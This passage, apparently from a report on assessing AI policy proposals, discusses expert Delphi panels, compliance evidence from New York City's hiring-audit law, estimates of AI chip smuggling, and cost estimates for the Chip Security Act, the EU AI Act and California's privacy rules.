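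However, going back to someone who has refused takes time and often requires a concession. With 70 approvals, each 95% likely to be granted at the first request, the sponsors should expect three or four initial refusals. If each took two months to resolve, the programme would be more than half a year late.

Grouping and renegotiation have improved the Chip Security Act's chances of passing. Its supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, so each chamber can decide on it and hundreds of other measures in a single vote. The version that passed the House committee had later deadlines and a looser test than the original. Changes that help a bill pass can also make it less likely to work. An assessor should therefore estimate the chance that a proposal becomes law in a form that would still reduce the harm, which may be much lower than the chance that something with the same title becomes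 law.

### Asking experts what is politically possible

Approvals inside government follow known procedures, but it is harder to judge whether a legislature will act. Many assessments rely on the writers' own opinion, as Convergence Analysis did in 2024 when it judged how likely Congress was to pass chip registration. A Delphi study collects opinions more systematically. The organisers send a questionnaire to a panel of experts, who answer without knowing who else is on the panel. The organisers then send back a summary of the answers and ask everyone to answer again. After two or more rounds, they report where the panel agrees. Anonymity is meant to make the experts respond to the arguments rather than defer to the panel's most senior member.

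Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar used this method at RAND, an American research organisation, for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). In January and February 2025, 24 US experts in AI technology and policy answered three rounds of questions about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They considered how far each could motivate developers to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

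The panel was not optimistic about any of the categories. It rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least. The experts were unsure whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and they thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues conclude that progress may have to come from the states, industry and non-profit organisations.

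By the last round, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They may have learned from each other's objections, but they may also have drifted towards the majority. Anonymity doesn't prevent this, since everyone still sees the group's answers.

The RAND panel's ranking is in tension with what Guha and colleagues found. Disclosure is relatively easy to adopt because it requires little of anyone, but for the same reason it may achieve little unless somebody verifies what companies disclose. That verification requires audits, which the panel put near the bottom. An assessor who simply picked the most feasible category could therefore choose a measure that has very little effect.

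*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi run in Europe in mid-2024. This variant of the Delphi method aims to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them on questions that have no correct answer. Participants rated statements about future AI policy from 1 to 5, separately for likelihood and desirability. One statement was that the EU would set up new ways for the public to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels.

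The panel tended to think the most desirable policies, including more public participation, were among the less likely. It also agreed that whether European AI rules last will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their scope or technical details. This suggests that administrative capacity deserves at least as much attention in an assessment as the wording of the law.

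The European study, however, departed from the usual method. Its organisers gave second-round participants only general findings from the first round and let new people join. Only 12 people took part in both rounds. The study is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to a panel that reconsiders its answers. Ojanen and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they wanted a range of views more than a consensus.

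### Small panels and old answers

Both panels were small. In a group of 24, each person accounts for about 4 percentage points. Even if the 24 had been a random sample of experts, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. When the European panel chose the greatest risks to democratic societies, 55% picked concentration of power and 46% picked disinformation, a difference of about two people in a first round of 22.

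Selection bias is a bigger worry than the panel's size, because a larger panel can have the same bias. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, and 29 (14%) answered at least once. Those who answered may care more about regulating AI than those who didn't. Only two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry. Companies can often delay or weaken a law, so a panel with so few of their staff could easily misjudge what is feasible.

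Political judgements also go out of date quickly. The RAND experts gave their answers in the first weeks of President Trump's second term, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, but the results appeared more than a year later, in March 2026. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

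The RAND panel's forecast could still prove right despite the election, because it covers five to ten years and concerns comprehensive federal measures, which Congress has not passed. But the experts were judging a political situation that lasted less than two years after they answered, and they might well answer differently now. California has also moved towards mandatory safety standards, which the panel thought unpromising.

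An assessor who relies on expert opinion should therefore report when the experts answered, since their answers may be published a year or more later. It also helps to list the events that would change the judgement, such as an election or a major accident. An assessor who had done this in 2025 would have known to revisit the rating for federal action after the November election.

The positions of the people who can block a bill are usually better evidence of its chances than a panel's view of a whole category of policies. By December 2026, the Chip Security Act had gained the support of a House committee, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the negotiators of the defence bill. An assessor relying on the RAND panel's low rating for government restrictions would probably have underestimated the Act's chances.

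## Estimating whether the proposal would reduce the harm

Even if a proposal becomes law and a competent agency runs it, the harm it targets may not change much. Nobody can observe the harm both with and without the proposal, so an assessor has to estimate the difference by combining parts for which there is some evidence.

### Coverage, compliance and effect

Suppose a law would require an independent audit of every frontier model before release. Three shares determine how much it would reduce the harm from AI models:

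- **Coverage** is the share of the baseline harm that comes from models the law applies to, say 0.9.
- **Compliance** is the share of that harm that comes from developers who obey, say 0.7.
- **Effect** is the share of the harm that an audit prevents when the developer obeys, say 0.5.

All three figures are invented. Their product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315, so the law would remove about 32% of the harm, even though each share is at least half. If Congress had a 50% chance of passing the law, the expected reduction would be about 16%.

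It is easy to overestimate compliance. If seven of ten developers obey, the compliance share is 0.7 only if all ten cause equal harm. If the three that refuse cause 60% of the harm, the share is 0.4 and the law reduces harm by 18%. Some developers would also have paid for audits without the law. If all ten cause equal harm but four of the seven that obey already commission audits, the law changes what only three developers do, and the reduction is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%.

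The share worth studying first is usually the one whose uncertainty could change the answer most. The assessor can vary one share at a time and hold the others at their best guesses:

| Share | Best guess | Plausible range | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.85–0.95 | 30–33% |
| Compliance | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | 23–41% |
| Effect | 0.5 | 0.1–0.8 | 6–50% |

Here the assessor should first research how much of the harm audits prevent. Suppose a government would support the law only if it removed at least 20% of the harm. Even with the lowest figures for both coverage and compliance, the law would remove 21%, so more research on them wouldn't change the decision. But if audits prevent less than about a third of the harm, the law would remove less than 20%.

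### Registries in other industries

Assessors seldom have direct evidence of the effect of a new kind of AI rule, so they use evidence from other industries. For example, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), written for Convergence Analysis, proposes that developers register frontier models with a national government before releasing them, and compares this with several existing registries.

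| Existing registry | What registrants report | What else regulators do |
|---|---|---|
| US food, drugs and medical devices | Facilities, products and manufacturing activities | Approve some products before sale and collect reports of harm |
| EU chemicals, above one tonne a year | Identity, uses and safety data | Require special authorisation for some chemicals and restrict others |
| US products containing nuclear material | Design, function, safety and limits on use | License, inspect and enforce safety standards |
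| US holders of dangerous biological agents | Which agents they handle, who has access and how they secure them | Inspect sites and check the backgrounds of key staff |

The comparison shows that governments routinely run registries, which is good evidence of feasibility. It is much weaker evidence of effectiveness, because the registries are accompanied by the other measures listed in the last column. If registered chemicals cause less harm than they used to, the restrictions on them may be the main reason. McKernon and colleagues want their registry to contain no licensing requirements or mandatory standards, so it would lack some of these measures.

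A model registry has four proposed purposes: to let governments monitor frontier AI, to identify the models that rules apply to, to make new rules possible, and to build expertise in government. These are good reasons to have a registry, but none of them reduces harm by itself. Even a registry that lists every dangerous model prevents harm only if an official reads the entry and can act on it. An assessor would also have to identify that action and estimate its effect.

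Analogies also mislead when the assessor picks only the successes. McKernon and colleagues include clinical trials among the things the US government registers, but sponsors often break the rules on reporting their results. New York City's list of the AI tools its agencies use is closer to the proposal. City & State (2026) reported that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. In response to a state review, a city spokesperson said the list published in March had a record number of entries. That may be progress, but it doesn't show how many tools are missing.

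### New York City's law on hiring software

Results from a similar AI rule already in force should be better evidence than an analogy with chemicals. Researchers have studied one such rule in detail, New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences in results by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants about the tools. The law doesn't forbid biased tools, but its supporters expected publicity, lawsuits and applicants' choices to push employers towards fairer ones.

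Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these documents in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit (5%), 13 had posted a notice (3%), and 11 had posted both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse jobs.

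About 95% of the employers had a document missing, and Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons, some lawful and some not. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look. It may still be searching for an auditor, may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. An outsider can't tell which reason applies, and so can't conclude that all these employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

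The law's definition of a covered tool causes much of the problem. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore apply to one employer but not to another that uses the same product, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

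As a result, the survey barely narrows down the compliance rate. The rate would be about 5% if the law covered all 391 employers, and 100% if it covered only the 18 that had published an audit.

The published audits are also a poor guide to bias in the tools. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search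 and did not explain why.

Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. Ignoring the law costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits by November 2024. The employers included only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Of the audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that nine of 386 ratios were that low, because one audit contains many ratios. The 13 different reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

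Missing data is a bigger difficulty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose that another 50 people of unknown sex had applied in the example above. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits and found that, in the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%. Some auditors had no real applicants and tested tools on invented ones, in some cases with scores from a random number generator. An audit based on random scores would probably find equal treatment whatever the tool did.

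DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city department in charge had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints under the law when they wrote, and without the test calls an assessor might have taken that to mean applicants were content. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

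None of this shows whether the law reduced discrimination. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, so the law did change some behaviour. But people presumably make those decisions now, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure their bias, so discrimination at that company could have risen or fallen.

Lawmakers could have avoided part of this uncertainty by writing the law differently. Both research teams recommend a central public collection of audits, and Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much the employer says it relies on the result. An assessor can ask for such changes while a bill is still a draft. Chip tracking involves less of this uncertainty because exporters know how many chips they have shipped.

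### Early evidence from other AI laws

Most other AI laws are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects. An EU code of practice for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much developers disclose, came out that December, only four months later. It concluded that the code had affected what companies disclosed but had not yet changed how much. A leader of the index had helped write the code, so he had little reason to play down its influence.

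*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compared 480 AI incidents with the requirements of the EU's AI Act. In 77.1% of them, it found no evidence of the monitoring that the act requires after a product goes on sale. But companies may monitor their products without publishing anything about it, so a lack of evidence doesn't prove a breach. The EU's data protection law applied to only 219 of the incidents, which suggests that EU law didn't cover some of the others at all. The sample also includes only incidents, so it leaves out cases in which monitoring prevented one.

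Even full compliance would not show that a proposal reduces the harm. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. As *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out, the act doesn't require independent tests of the marks, or require companies to test them in the same way. Every provider could therefore comply without anyone knowing how often the marks survive ordinary editing. Similarly, a developer can meet a duty to publish a safety framework, which explains how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and later weaken what the framework promises. This makes it useful to track revisions, as *Silent Revision* (2026) does by comparing every public version of twelve developers' frameworks with the developers' own accounts of the changes.

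Penalties predict compliance better than good intentions do. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that developers who break California's law on disclosing training data risk penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while disclosure could expose them to much larger claims under copyright or privacy law. Staying silent may therefore be rational for them, as it may be for New York employers with a bad audit. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which makes compliance more attractive if regulators are willing to impose them.

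An assessor can't tell whether enforcement will work by reading the law alone. Prabhakar and colleagues' framework for rating national AI rules scores enforceability by whether a text provides for monitoring, penalties and legal force. Local Law 144 would presumably score some points because it sets daily fines and names an enforcement agency, yet the Comptroller found that enforcement hardly worked.

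### What expert ratings measure

Where there are no results to study, assessors can ask experts. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 people, of whom 76 took part. They rated 27 measures that developers of large general-purpose models could take, such as filtering dangerous requests or registering large training runs in advance. For each measure, they said how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and discrimination. They could also mark a measure as not technically feasible. These were among the top results, with a range where agreement differed between the four risks:

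| Measure | Agreed it would be effective | Considered it technically feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% | 98% |
| Outside review of how companies test | 63–83% | 97% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | 99% |

The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, and almost two thirds of the experts included outside audits. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

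These percentages count experts, so they don't show how much harm a measure would prevent. A measure scores 100% if every expert expects it to cut a risk by 5% and considers that effective. If half the experts expect a measure to cut the risk by 60% and the other half expect it to do nothing, it scores 50%, even though its average expected effect is a 30% cut. The feasibility scoring also favors high results, since an expert with no view on the engineering could leave the "not feasible" option unselected.

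Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to imagine that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that the regulator was competent. This was a sensible way to isolate a measure's effect, but the resulting ratings don't account for poor compliance or administration. Outside audits scored well under these assumptions, but New York's law shows what can happen when they don't hold. The assumptions may also help explain why audits did better in this study than with RAND's panel, which put mandatory audits near the bottom. RAND had also asked a different question, which was how far each policy could motivate developers.

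The choice of measures and the makeup of the panel may both have raised the scores. Uuk and colleagues chose measures partly because experts had already recommended similar ones or because there was evidence that the measures had worked in related fields, so broad approval is not surprising. People from industry, who may know best which measures are hard to carry out, made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% (about six people) of those who answered.

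The ratings also overlap with other evidence. Many experts supported incident reporting by pointing to successful reporting systems in industries such as aviation. An assessor who treats the aviation analogy and the experts' high rating as separate evidence would count the same evidence twice. A more useful survey would ask experts to estimate three numbers separately: the share of the harm a measure covers, the share of developers who would comply, and the share of the harm it would prevent among those who did.

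### How much chip smuggling there is to stop

No government has results from a law like the Chip Security Act, so an estimate of its effect has to come from a model. The model must include an estimate of how much smuggling occurs, because that is the most that tracking could prevent.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one newer chip can count as several. The two estimates cover different periods and use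 different units, and neither contradicts the figure of 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 that Tavenner cites.

The ranges are wide because each source captures smuggling only indirectly. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but they miss smugglers whom nobody has caught. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called this data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers could easily exaggerate or advertise the same chips twice. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's trade records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two countries classify goods.

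These estimates set a limit on what tracking could have achieved so far. In the median estimate from Epoch AI, smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI's figures also imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. If that amount is held constant, smuggled chips would be about 19% of the total at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end. A perfect tracking system, in place from the start, could have removed that share of China's computing power if buyers had found no replacements.

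Chinese companies that couldn't get smuggled chips would probably have found other sources of computing power. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes how pressure on one source can push buyers towards another. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, in some cases through intermediaries that hide who the customer is. In January 2026 BIS also began to consider licences for sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip one step below the best, under a rule that IFP estimates could allow exports of up to a million chips. An H200 is at least as powerful as an H100, so full use of the rule would supply more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. China might not let its companies buy that many, since it reportedly makes some import approvals conditional on purchases of Chinese chips.

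Replacement adds a fourth share to the calculation for future smuggling. Suppose, again with invented figures, that tracking covers 80% of the chips that smugglers would otherwise deliver, the check keeps working on 70% of those, BIS stops or deters half of the deliveries that remain visible, and buyers replace half of what they lose. Smuggled computing power would then fall by a net 14% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.14). If smuggled chips would otherwise continue to provide a third of China's computing power, tracking would cut China's total by about 5%.

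Better estimates of smuggling would narrow that result less than better evidence on whether buyers replace the chips they lose. Across Epoch AI's range of smuggling estimates, the cut would run from about 3% to about 8%. It would be zero if buyers replaced everything they lost, and about 9% if they replaced nothing. An assessor with time for only one more study should probably look at what buyers do when a shipment fails to arrive. Some of the evidence is public. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions.

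Fewer chips may not lead to less capable AI. Chatham House considers the link weak because developers can also improve models through better algorithms, and it cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built highly competitive models despite the controls. DeepSeek's success doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because the relevant comparison is with what it would have built with more chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

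How much a 5% cut matters depends on the goal. Tang and Tran point out that the US government has not decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or only influence the conditions under which it develops. A 5% cut would not cap that capability. If China's computing power doubled every year, a lasting 5% cut would mean that it reached any given level about 27 days later.

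## Estimating what the proposal would cost

A proposal can affect three groups. Taxpayers fund the officials who run it, firms pay to comply, and other people may face higher prices, lose their jobs or miss out on products. The costs to each group can differ so much that an estimate of "the cost" means little unless the assessor says who bears it.

Most of a proposal's cost can fall outside the government's budget, as with the rules California adopted in 2025 on automated decisions about people, privacy risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimated the agency's own extra costs at $44,625 once and $129,035 a year after that. It projected that businesses would spend $4.8 billion over ten years, and that the state would lose 92,000 jobs in 2028 before gaining more than that later. The agency would spend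 about $1.3 million over the same ten years, so businesses would spend roughly $3,600 for every dollar of public money. The small sum for the agency also suggests that enforcement may be weak, since $129,035 a year pays for about one official.

Adding the three costs together can count the same cost twice. If a firm spends $1 million on compliance and raises its prices to recover the money, its customers pay instead, but the total cost is still $1 million. A licence fee is an expense for the firm and income for the government, so the only real cost is the work the fee pays for. Wider economic costs belong in the total only when the other two don't already include them, for example when a company withdraws a product that people wanted to buy.

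### The standard cost model

Officials usually estimate compliance costs with a formula called the standard cost model:

annual cost = hours per task × hourly cost × number of firms × times a year

A law that makes 20 frontier developers file a safety report every quarter would cost $1.6 million a year if each report took 200 hours and an hour of staff time cost $100 (200 × $100 × 20 × 4).

The hourly cost is usually the easiest input to check because governments publish wage statistics, though these leave out the insurance, pensions and payroll taxes that employers also pay. The hours are harder to estimate because no firm has filed a report yet. If a report takes 500 hours instead of 200, the total rises from $1.6 million to $4 million. The number of firms depends on how the law defines a frontier developer. At 200 hours per report, a definition that covers 60 firms instead of 20 raises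 the total to $4.8 million. If the law requires a report after each incident instead of each quarter, the number of reports per year is also a guess.

The estimate multiplies four guesses, so their errors multiply too. The law would cost $80,000 a year if 10 developers each filed one report that took 100 hours at $80 an hour, and $54 million if 60 developers each filed 12 reports that took 500 hours at $150 an hour. Either extreme is unlikely because all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction, so here too it is better to vary one input at a time.

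An estimate should list set-up costs separately from annual costs. If each of the 20 developers also spends 1,000 hours building a reporting system, that adds $2 million, so the law costs $3.6 million in its first year and $1.6 million in each later year. Both figures are accurate, so an opponent can quote the first-year cost and a supporter the cost in later years.

The formula should also leave out work that firms already do. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) did this when it costed a small rule that would make businesses put a link to their privacy policy inside their mobile apps. It started with 52,326 businesses, assumed that 43% had an app and that 65% of those apps lacked the link, and allowed half an hour of a software developer's time at $91.14 an hour:

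52,326 × 0.43 × 0.65 × 0.5 × $91.14 ≈ $666,000

Without adjusting for the 65%, the estimate would have been about $1 million. The difference hardly matters for a link in an app, but the same adjustment can change the estimate for a large law by billions of dollars.

### The official estimate for the Chip Security Act

In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office estimates for Congress what bills would cost the government. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), published on 1 May, estimates the cost of the committee's March version of the bill. The office expected the bill to create enough extra work at BIS for ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each per year. That is $2.4 million a year, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031, with less spending in the first year than in the later ones. The $12 million is an estimate of what the work would cost, and BIS would receive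 the money only if Congress provided it.

The ten employees would write the regulations, process licence applications, identify exporters who lack a licence and prepare reports for Congress. Their listed duties don't include investigating chips that fail a check. In the earlier invented example, a million chips produced 19,400 alarms. At ten hours per alarm, BIS would need 194,000 hours, or about 108 more people working 1,800 hours a year, costing about $26 million annually. If the alarms came from only 500 sites and each site took 40 hours to clear, BIS would need about 11 more people. The official figure could be reasonable or far too low, depending on which mechanism Commerce picks and how often it raises an alarm.

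The estimate is much less informative about industry's costs. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, the budget office has to tell Congress whether a bill would impose duties on private firms that cost more than a set amount, which was $214 million a year in 2026. It found that the duties in the Chip Security Act would cost less than that. The office didn't estimate what the chip industry would spend on tracking, so its finding doesn't show that this spending would be below $214 million a year.

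Because the law does not presume that BIS will grant an export licence, the budget office treats any new requirement for getting or keeping one as a condition of a permission, which the 1995 statute doesn't count as a mandate. This covers audits, attestations and location trackers when a licence requires them. The only duty the office did count as a mandate applies to firms that need no licence but help to make, sell or move the chips. They would have to give Commerce information on request, and the office expected them to have it ready.

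Few chip companies could afford to avoid the conditions by not exporting, so an assessor should count what the conditions would cost them. The standard cost model gives a rough estimate. Suppose exporters had to audit 500 foreign data centres twice a year, and each audit took 80 hours at $150 an hour. On these invented figures, they would spend 80 × $150 × 500 × 2 = $12 million a year, as much every year as the government would spend by 2031. Travel and engineering would add to that. With a million chips covered, the total would reach $214 million only if the mechanism cost $214 per chip per year.

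The Congressional Budget Office also expected BIS to deny more export licences under the bill. It counted the resulting penalties, which it put at less than $500,000 over ten years, but not the lost sales. Some of those sales would have been to smugglers, which the bill is meant to prevent, and others to honest buyers whose data centres couldn't pass the check. Only the lost sales to honest buyers are an unwanted cost of the bill, though the seller loses the revenue either way.

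### The dispute over the EU AI Act

A 2021 dispute over the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had just proposed, centred on coverage and existing practice. The act places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that decide who gets into a school. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used the standard cost model to estimate the cost of five of these requirements, which concerned training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. For a company that did not already meet any of the five, the estimated cost of compliance was about 17% of what it invested in an AI system.

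In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published the report that July, and the €31 billion figure made headlines.

CEPS, the Brussels research institute that had led the Commission's study, replied in September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It said that the Center had probably multiplied the study's 17% by the highest forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. If so, that forecast was about €180 billion. But the main requirements applied only to high-risk systems, which the study had assumed were 10% of all AI systems and the Commission expected to be between 5% and 15%. Companies also did some of the required work anyway, such as checking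 that their systems were accurate.

The effect of each assumption is easy to work out from the €31 billion:

| Share of AI investment covered | Required work that firms already do | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | €31 billion |
| 15% | None | €4.7 billion |
| 10% | None | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Half (an invented figure) | €1.6 billion |
| 5% | None | €1.6 billion |

Most of the gap comes from coverage, because covering 10% of systems instead of all of them divides the cost by ten. Existing practice would lower the cost as much only if firms already did 90% of the required work.

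On coverage, CEPS had the better argument. The proposal listed particular uses of AI and could not be read as covering every system. The Center's paper acknowledged that the act was mostly about high-risk AI, but counted whole sectors as high-risk, including education, health and finance, which together made up about 35% of the economy. At 35% coverage the cost would be about €11 billion, which is still too high if only a few uses in each sector qualify. But CEPS's 10% figure was also an assumption, and CEPS accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge it. Both sides agreed that the share of AI covered was the number that mattered. Mueller said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

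They also disagreed about quality management systems, the documented procedures that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center told small businesses to expect costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, probably by adding a year of maintenance to the highest setup cost. Commission staff had left the cost out of their impact assessment because they believed most companies making AI systems already had such procedures.

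Each position fits some firms. A maker of medical devices probably has a quality management system, but a start-up with five employees probably doesn't. If 80% of providers have one and pay nothing, and the rest pay the upper estimate of €330,000, the average set-up cost is €66,000, an amount no firm pays. An assessor should report what the firms without a system would pay, since they are the ones that might give up on a product.

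Both sides also had a stake in the argument. CEPS was defending its own study, while Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* describes the Center as "a high-profile US lobbyist" and also criticises the Commission's analysis. According to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE later put the cost of complying with the act at €3.3 billion a year. Over five years that would be €16.5 billion, which falls between the two earlier totals. It isn't directly comparable with those 2021 figures, because lawmakers changed the act before adopting it and the AI industry is now much larger.

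In 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify the act. According to the Council of the European Union, the package centralises oversight of many AI systems in the Commission's AI Office, makes it easier to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, and lets more companies test products in regulatory sandboxes, which are trials under a regulator's supervision. In the standard cost model, such changes mostly reduce the hours per task. Centralised oversight may save a company from dealing with several national authorities, but it moves work to the AI Office, so part of the private saving becomes a public cost.

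Estimates of what simplifying the act would save depend on the same assumption as the disputed estimates of its cost, which is the share of AI investment the act covers. A 10% cut in compliance costs would save €310 million over five years if the act covers 10% of AI investment, and €3.1 billion if it covers all of it. Someone who accepts the low estimate of the act's cost therefore can't also accept a very high estimate of the savings.

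### How California's estimate fell

The California Privacy Protection Agency had even less information about coverage, with no data on how many businesses used automated tools in ways that the rules on automated decisions would cover. Its preliminary *Economic Assessment* (July 2024) put the first-year cost of those rules at $1.43 billion if they applied to all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law. That is about $27,400 per business, or 300 hours of a software developer's time.

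In August the California Privacy Protection Agency calculated the cost of this part of the rules for three levels of coverage: $358 million if the rules covered 25% of businesses, $716 million for 50% and $1,432 million for 100%. Its *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) gives a single figure, the average of $835 million, out of a first-year total of $3.5 billion. Using the average amounts to assuming that the rules would cover 58% of businesses, a share for which the agency had no evidence.

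The California Department of Finance (2024) reviewed the assessment in September. It generally accepted the method but questioned the projections for the wider economy. For instance, the agency had called a 5.5% fall in investment across the state "small", then projected that the rules would make investment nearly 36% higher by 2036. The department asked the agency to explain why privacy rules would have such large effects.

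A harsher review came from two consultants whom the California Chamber of Commerce had hired. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, argued that the costs were too low and the benefits far too high. Their main points vary in strength:

- **Pay.** The agency used wages without benefits or overtime. Genest and Williams thought these would add at least 30%, or more than $1 billion in the first year. This is a sound criticism, because the formula needs the full cost of an hour's work.
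- **Businesses outside California.** The agency counted only firms with employees in the state, although many others sell to Californians. Adding them might raise the first-year cost by several billion dollars. A state can reasonably leave out costs that fall elsewhere, but Californians would bear some of them if sellers raised prices or stopped serving the state.
- **Running costs.** A business that lets people opt out of automated decisions needs staff to make those decisions instead. The agency did include $125 million to $250 million a year in continuing costs for this part of the rules, but it derived them from the first-year figure and did not estimate the work itself.
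- **Lost innovation.** Genest and Williams cited a forecast that AI could raise economic output by 7%, and said that slowing its adoption even slightly would cost California tens of billions of dollars a year. They gave no evidence of how much the rules would slow it, so this is the weakest of the four.

Genest and Williams also found a mistake in the agency's estimate of the benefits, which came mainly from preventing cybercrime. To project future losses, the agency had divided the total percentage increase over several years by the number of years, and then compounded the result. If losses rise from $100 million to $800 million in seven years, for example, the increase is 700%. Dividing by seven gives 100% a year, but losses that doubled every year would reach $12.8 billion. The correct rate is about 35%, since 1.35⁷ ≈ 8. With corrected rates, Genest and Williams projected that California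 businesses would lose $9.2 billion in 2036, compared with the agency's projection of $105.2 billion.

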